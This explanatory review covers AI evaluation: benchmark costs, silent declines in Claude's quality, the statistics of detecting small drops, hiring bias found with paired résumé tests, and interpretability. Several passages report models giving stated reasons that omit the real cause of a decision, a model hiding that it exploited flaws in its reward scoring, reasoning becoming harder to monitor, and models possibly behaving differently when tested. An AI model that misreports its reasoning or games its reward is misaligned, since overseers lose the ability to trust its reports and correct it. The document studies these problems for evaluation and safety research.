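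*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test agents on nine benchmarks, with only one run per combination of model and agent software. A typical run of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, cost $140, but the most expensive run cost $2,829. Doing that run six times, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, would cost about $17,000.

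Evaluation costs were still substantial later in 2026. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass through SWE-bench Verified with a leading model at several hundred dollars. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for the physical world, reports that a standard attempt by GPT-6 Astra at the Embodied First Exam benchmark cost $27.10 on average.

Readers often cannot find out what a test cost. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found no running costs reported in any of eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks. A single auditor scored each paper once and, for two of them, relied on the abstract and the code repository, so the audit could have missed a figure. Without the cost, a reader may not know whether a score came from one attempt or from the best of a thousand. High costs also give testers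 a reason to run only some of the tasks, which makes scores hard to compare if the testers do not say so.

Choosing those tasks carefully can preserve the ranking of agents. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. When the agents ran on software that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but it was much worse at predicting their scores. A tester who drops half the tasks can run each of the others twice for about the same price, but will learn more about which agent is better than about how often each succeeds.

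## Declines in Claude's quality that tests did not detect

A model's answers can get worse after its release even if nobody changes its weights. This happened to Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 and again in spring 2026. Both times, users complained for weeks before the company found all the causes, and its tests gave little sign of a problem. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's servers, so most of the evidence about the causes comes from the company.

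### Three faults in August and September 2025

The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company had set up these servers for an upcoming option that would let Claude take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to them and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

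Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people got far more bad answers than average. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

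The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an early notice, apparently about the same fault, in which Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1.

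The third fault affected the software that chooses each token. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made it drop the most likely one. If the next word should almost certainly have been "Paris", the software then picked from the remaining, improbable words.

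Anthropic's engineers had already seen the most likely token disappear in December 2024. They traced this to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler fault. The fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault's behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. The company has not published the share of requests affected by the second and third faults.

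### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks an update with benchmarks and safety tests, then releases it to a small group first. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model may write a faulty line of code and correct it after getting an error message, so it still passes the test, although a user would have to wait longer.

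Complaints were also hard to interpret. If 100,000 people each give a model five tasks a day and it fails 20% of the time, about 5,800 of them will see at least three failures on any given day by chance. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different models, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine server change.

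Detailed reports from users eventually helped Anthropic isolate the first two faults it confirmed, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In Claude Code, a layer of software adds settings and instructions to what a user types before sending it to the model. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a second wave of complaints to three changes in this layer. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who used the API, through which other software sends requests directly to Claude.

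In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company told users about the change. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

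The second was a bug in a change meant to save computing. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. As Claude continued working, it had less and less record of its decisions, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

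This fault got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which ordinary benchmark runs are unlikely to include. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the fault on 10 April.

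The third change was an instruction to be brief. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, and told Claude Code's models to use at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in final answers, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During its investigation, Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

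Anthropic did not name that test, say how many questions it had, or explain whether 3% meant percentage points or a proportion of the score. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, at least one will do so 64% of the time. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing one instruction also has little downside, so Anthropic had good reason to act on the result.

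### How many questions a small decline requires

Suppose one version of a model would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly and the next version would answer 77%. A tester gives each version its own random set of n questions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940.

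The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the power. A common shortcut uses the first version's variance for both versions and gives about 2,800 questions per version. If the 3% drop is relative to the score, so that 80% becomes 77.6%, the tester needs about 4,500.

Most benchmarks are much smaller. With 500 questions per version, as in SWE-bench Verified, a tester would detect the fall from 80% to 77% only about one time in five, and the worse version would get the higher score about one time in eight.

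A paired comparison, which gives both versions the same questions, usually needs fewer of them. Only the questions on which exactly one version succeeds reveal a difference. If d is their share of the total, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03².

Suppose that on 8% of the questions only the old version is right, and on another 5% only the new version is right. Then d is 13%, and the tester needs about 1,120 questions. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, d would be 33.8% and the formula would again give 2,940, so the reduction in questions depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

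After the 2025 faults, the company MarginLab set up an outside tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a day's score has to move by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 results and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 results. The tracker would still miss a real fall exactly as large as the threshold about half the time.

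The tracker can detect a lasting decline. Early in 2026, before the three spring changes, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a post by qwesr123 on the forum Hacker News, pointed to a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. But the brevity instruction was in place for only four days, enough time for the tracker to collect 200 results.

### Faults that affect few requests

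A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect, because the unaffected requests dilute its effect on the overall success rate. The table shows the results of the first formula for a hypothetical fault that lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% on the requests it affects.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in overall score | Questions needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | about 80 |
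| 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |

The 20-point fall is only an example, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its worst. Even the 2,600 questions would have had to be sent during the worst hour to detect the fall.

Looking for a specific symptom takes far less work than measuring average quality. A program can search English answers for Thai characters without knowing the right answers. If one answer in 10,000 contained them, a search of 30,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters to its release process after the 2025 faults, but such checks catch only the symptoms that someone has thought to look for.

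### One name for different systems

A user who chooses Claude Sonnet 4 sees the model's name but not the weights, chips, settings or hidden instructions that produce the answer. On 31 August 2025, two people testing Sonnet 4 in the same minute could have reached differently configured servers, and neither they nor their readers would have known that the servers differed.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies disclose about the models they serve. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published figures from safety tests. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the published tests. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the company's API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not say which dated version OpenAI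 tested.

Companies design some model names to be reused for successive models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind the name across ten documented releases. The same model can also behave differently at different hosting companies. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have. Of seven hosts in the audit, only Together AI disclosed how precisely it stores each model's numbers, which can affect the answers. Abraham did the scoring alone from public information, so the audit measures what companies disclose, not how carefully they run their services.

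Companies sometimes hide a drop in quality on purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 originally gave weaker help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the practice in its system card, a published report on the model, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Even so, it could affect most of the questions in a test of AI research skills. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible. According to a changelog entry of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier edition described the initial version of these safeguards.

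Updates and retirements also prevent other researchers from repeating an experiment. In his 2024 slides *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives the example of someone who tests GPT in January and a colleague who repeats the test in July, when GPT is a different model. When a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test at all. Many papers relied on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is no longer available. Retirement dates can vary between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Claude 3 Haiku left Anthropic's API on 20 April 2026, 143 days before the end date that Amazon Bedrock listed.

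### Ways to notice a decline

Fixed versions prevent a company from replacing a model under the same name, but they would not have prevented either of Claude's declines, because the weights did not change. Researchers can control much more of the system by downloading a model and running it themselves. Reiter recommends this, but notes that reviewers then complain about out-of-date models.

The hosting company Replicate offers a partial solution by labeling each deployment with a fingerprint calculated from its contents and keeping old deployments available. A researcher who records the fingerprint can return to the same deployment later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they examined.

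Continuous tests of the live service can detect changes that a version number does not show. Measuring accuracy every day is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that look for any change in a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some services return, and can detect a single step of extra training. However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

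*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its output alone. The method finds prompts for which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters how often each answer appears, then sends those prompts repeatedly. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind.

These tests show that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs a few hundred requests to detect a provider that secretly sends 10% of them to another model. At the first Claude fault's rate of 0.8%, only two or three of 300 requests would be affected. A test of the API would also have missed all three 2026 changes, because they were in Claude Code.

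Publishing a model's settings helps users learn about deliberate changes. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic announced the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code's public changelog and in a message in the program. Users could then raise the setting again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who wanted the same notice for changes to the hidden instructions, since Anthropic had published benchmark scores obtained with older instructions. Anthropic could not have announced the deleted reasoning in a changelog, because it did not know about it.

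User reports cover situations that testers do not think of, such as returning to a session after lunch. They can also reveal a fault that looks small in an average, because one user may get many bad answers in a row. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code, which fits the causes Anthropic later reported. But she dated the decline to February, before the first of the three changes. Anthropic replied that part of the evidence came from a display change that hid the model's reasoning without reducing it.

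Other outside evidence was weaker. The benchmark maker BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test and called the model "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. VentureBeat reports that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the model's score had fallen by only about two points.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence about whether Claude Code got worse in March.

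### Whether the first set of changes was enough

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it had developed tests that better distinguished working software from broken software, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also promised better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy.

These measures may have worked for the part of the system that failed in 2025. Anthropic says that in the second episode, in 2026, it could immediately confirm that the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected. But the measures did not protect Claude Code users. Anthropic's staff began investigating complaints in early March, but at first they could not reproduce the problems in tests or in their own use of the product. The lower reasoning effort in 2026 lasted 34 days, slightly longer than the 30 days that the 2025 misrouting lasted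 before its first fix.

Anthropic had measured the loss of quality from the lower effort setting but misjudged how much users would mind, so better detection would not have prevented that change. The other two changes show gaps in its testing. The live tests either did not cover long, interrupted Claude Code sessions or were not sensitive enough to detect the missing reasoning, and the tests of the brevity instruction were too narrow.

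Anthropic's response in April 2026 addressed these gaps more directly. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the hidden instructions, and engineers will keep checking the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will get a longer trial and a gradual release. A gradual release limits how many people a fault can harm, but it also makes the fault harder to detect in an average across all users, so Anthropic will have to compare users who have the change with those who don't.

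## Hiring decisions whose stated reasons leave out the cause

Anthropic's engineers eventually traced the declines in Claude's quality to settings and ordinary software around the model. A bad decision that comes from the weights themselves can't be traced to a faulty line of code, but anyone can ask a language model for its reasons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether those reasons reveal the influence of an applicant's race or gender on a hiring decision. Changing the signals of race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either one.

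### The same résumé under two names

Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic gave language models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each applicant. The versions of each résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short legal reminder, and another ruled out discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups.

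With a simple prompt, four models with published weights recommended Black and White applicants at rates within two percentage points of each other. More realistic prompts added details such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one of the four, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

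The largest gap in any test, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they left it out.

Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

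Mistral's gap probably grew partly because the model became more selective. It recommended 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. If a name changes the model's score for "yes" by a small fixed amount, the effect on the interview rate p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.11 at 87% and 0.24 at 40%. This effect would widen a 2-point gap to about 4 points, far short of 11.

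The study's error bars are probably too narrow. They treat results from the four instructions as independent, although all four used the same résumés.

### What the models gave as reasons

Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' written reasoning for words related to race and gender, and had GPT-4o read it as well. Neither method found any mention of either, even in tests with significant gaps. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a built-in reasoning mode, and found the 63 reversed decisions in a test where it recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often.

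In one published pair of examples, Claude assessed the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The résumé described about 20 years of military and government IT work and an engineering degree. Claude recommended interviewing Williams, saying that the core skills would carry over to a private company. It rejected Baker, citing his mostly military and government experience among its reasons. It criticised the résumé's format in both cases.

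Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so a manager who read only Baker's rejection would have no reason to suspect that his name had mattered. The pair also cannot show whether race or gender made the difference, because both changed.

### What a changed name can show

A paired test can reveal the effect of a name because everything else in the prompt stays the same. For example, a model could assess each of 100 résumés twice, once with a name common among Black Americans and once with a name common among White Americans.

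| | Interview with the White-coded name | Reject with the White-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| **Interview with the Black-coded name** | 33 | 14 |
| **Reject with the Black-coded name** | 3 | 50 |

The model recommends 47 applicants with the Black-coded name and 36 with the White-coded name, a gap of 11 points. The gap comes entirely from the 17 résumés where the decision changed with the name, 14 in favour of the Black-coded name and 3 in favour of the White-coded name. If the name had no effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the name almost certainly mattered.

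The name may not have caused all 17 reversals, because a model that draws tokens at random can reverse a decision even when the prompt stays the same. Since three reversals favoured the White-coded name, chance may also account for about three of the 14 in the other direction. To find out whether the name matters for a particular applicant, a tester would have to run each version of the résumé many times. If one name gets an interview in 60% of runs and the other in 30%, the name matters for that résumé.

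Chance may also have produced some of Claude's 63 reversals, and in those cases its reasoning would have been right not to mention race or gender. But chance alone does not explain a gap of 10 points or more well, so signals of race or gender must have influenced some of the decisions.

A paired test shows that the name mattered, but not what the model inferred from it. Names can suggest an applicant's age or social class as well as race. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by using many names or by signalling race another way.

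### Tests on newer models

Later paired tests have also found gaps between groups. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to leading models of mid-2026, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. They report that the direction of bias reversed between older and newer generations. The only model that favoured White-coded names also favoured male ones. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female ones, the same combination that Karvonen and Marks found.

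A test of this size can measure small gaps. If 17% of the pairs received different decisions, as in the example above, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about half a percentage point, compared with about eight points for 100 pairs.

The direction of gender bias depends on the test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites an evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also cites conflicting results and suggests that task framing and gendered wording in job descriptions may explain the difference.

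### Removing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's internal calculations. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the activations, called a direction.

To find a direction for race, the researchers ran the models on artificial scenarios about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1 and calculated the midpoint between the two groups along it. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read a résumé, they then adjusted its activations at every layer and every token. For one direction, the formula is

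v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint.

Suppose activations for scenarios about Black people average 3 along the race direction and those for scenarios about White people average −1, so the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.6 moves down to 1, and one at −0.4 moves up to 1. The model can then no longer distinguish the two résumés by their position along this direction, but it might still distinguish them in another way.

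After the edit, the gaps were usually below one point and always below 2.5. When résumés contained no name but listed a college alumni network, the models had favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those of Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, but neutralising the direction for race reduced this gap too, so the models had probably inferred the applicants' race.

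The edit had side effects. It lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points and, with the realistic prompt, raised the share of applicants that Gemma 3 12B recommended from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But even if the model had started with gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have lifted the average by only about 12 points, not 13.5, so the edit must have affected something else as well.

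Outsiders can edit activations only if they have the model's weights. The 63 unexplained reversals came from Claude, but the successful edits were all on models with published weights, so the study does not show what happened inside Claude.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's account of its own work can be wrong even on a subject as neutral as arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two processes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

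When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace showed no sign of this method. Training did not require Claude's description of how it adds to match how it actually adds. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights.

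*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method behind this result. A network's individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a second set of units, called features, to imitate them. Features are easier to interpret because few are active at once. The team used 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

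For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly each active feature influences the other features and the answer. It removes the weakest links and draws the rest as a graph. Researchers then group related features by hand. The graph describes the imitation, so they also test its predictions on the original model.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that Claude first identified the state as Texas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

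A similar test confirmed the role of the last-digit features. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of a journal citation. Adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal's first volume, 1959, gives 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

Much of the computation remains unexplained. The imitation is imperfect, so the graph includes "error nodes", which represent the difference from the original model but have no interpretation. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain why the model drew on some earlier words and not others. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they explained only a small fraction of what the model did. A hiring decision that depends on a whole résumé and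 a page about company culture would presumably be much harder to trace than a sum.

### Hints that reasoning traces leave out

Paired tests can also measure how often a model's reasoning mentions something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

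Internal tracing has shown one way a model's stated reasons can leave out the cause of its answer. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. The written steps appeared to derive the answer, but the model had produced them to fit it.

Newer tests often check whether a reader of the trace could detect the influence, even if the model does not state it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied four such tests to 12 models. One adds answer hints to difficult science questions, and another gives the model saved information about a user that could sway its recommendations. A separate monitor reads the trace without the final answer and judges whether the added material affected the response. This standard is easier to meet than explicit admission, since a monitor may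 notice that the reasoning leans towards the hinted answer.

Reasoning traces from the most recent models may reveal less than those from their predecessors. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also cites a report by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as pretraining improves.

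Karvonen and Marks suggest that traces are more reliable on tasks too hard for a model to do without written steps. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide without them and still write a plausible justification. If they are right, the number of tasks on which a trace can leave out the real cause will grow as models do more of their reasoning internally.

### Readable neurons and unexplained decisions

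Researchers disagree about how well they can expect to understand the inside of a model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

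Two studies from November support the general claim. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

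Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternatives were random text. The team also replaced a neuron's strong activity with a simulation produced from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions are therefore informative but incomplete.

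Knowing what each neuron does still does not explain a decision. A neuron that responds to names common among Black Americans might be active while a model processes Tamika Williams's résumé, but this would show only that the model had detected the name. A researcher would have to change the neuron's activity and see whether the recommendation changed to show that the neuron affected the decision. A full explanation would also have to include how the neuron combined with those for military experience, the engineering degree and everything else that mattered.

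*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous group's reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, a 27-billion-weight model that was also in the hiring study. For that model, a résumé of 1,000 tokens would involve 286 million activations.

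A single decision may depend on only a small fraction of a model's neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace an output through the original neurons, avoiding the errors that a replacement model introduces. But borderline hiring decisions, which a change of the applicant's name is most likely to reverse, may depend on small contributions that a simplified trace leaves out.

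Partial knowledge can still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, without disclosing that it did so. For example, the software gave higher scores to poems with an extra rhyme at the end. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. However, the feature was easier to recognise because the researchers already knew what behaviour the model had learned not to disclose.

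In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including investigating why a model misbehaved in a particular incident.

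### When testing behaviour is enough

An employer may not need to know how a model reaches its decisions to test it for discrimination. Economists have long studied discrimination by people without observing their reasoning. In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same design to language models and notes that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. If a model treats paired applicants alike on the employer's own prompts and résumés, the employer has good evidence that the model is not discriminating on the factors tested, regardless of its stated reasons.

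That evidence may not hold when conditions change. An audit with the simple prompt would have found gaps of less than two points in all four models with published weights. If an employer then added its name and a page about its culture to the prompt, the gap could have grown to 11 points, and the earlier audit would not have shown it. The obvious precaution is to repeat the audit after every change to the prompt or the model.

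Testing every combination in advance takes far more work. If 17% of paired decisions differ, detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 525 pairs, by the paired-comparison formula used above. Ten details that a prompt may include or leave out make 1,024 combinations, so testing them all would require just over a million decisions. Software can make that many, but someone has to think of the ten details and of every applicant characteristic that might matter. Karvonen and Marks, for instance, did not test for age or disability and looked at only two racial groups.

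Changing the activations offers some protection in untested situations, since a direction found in artificial scenarios also worked on real résumés and on college names. But Karvonen and Marks had to run paired tests again to tell that it worked. They also note that if a model recognises that it is being tested, its answers alone may not show whether it would treat real applicants the same way, and that more pairs would not solve this problem.
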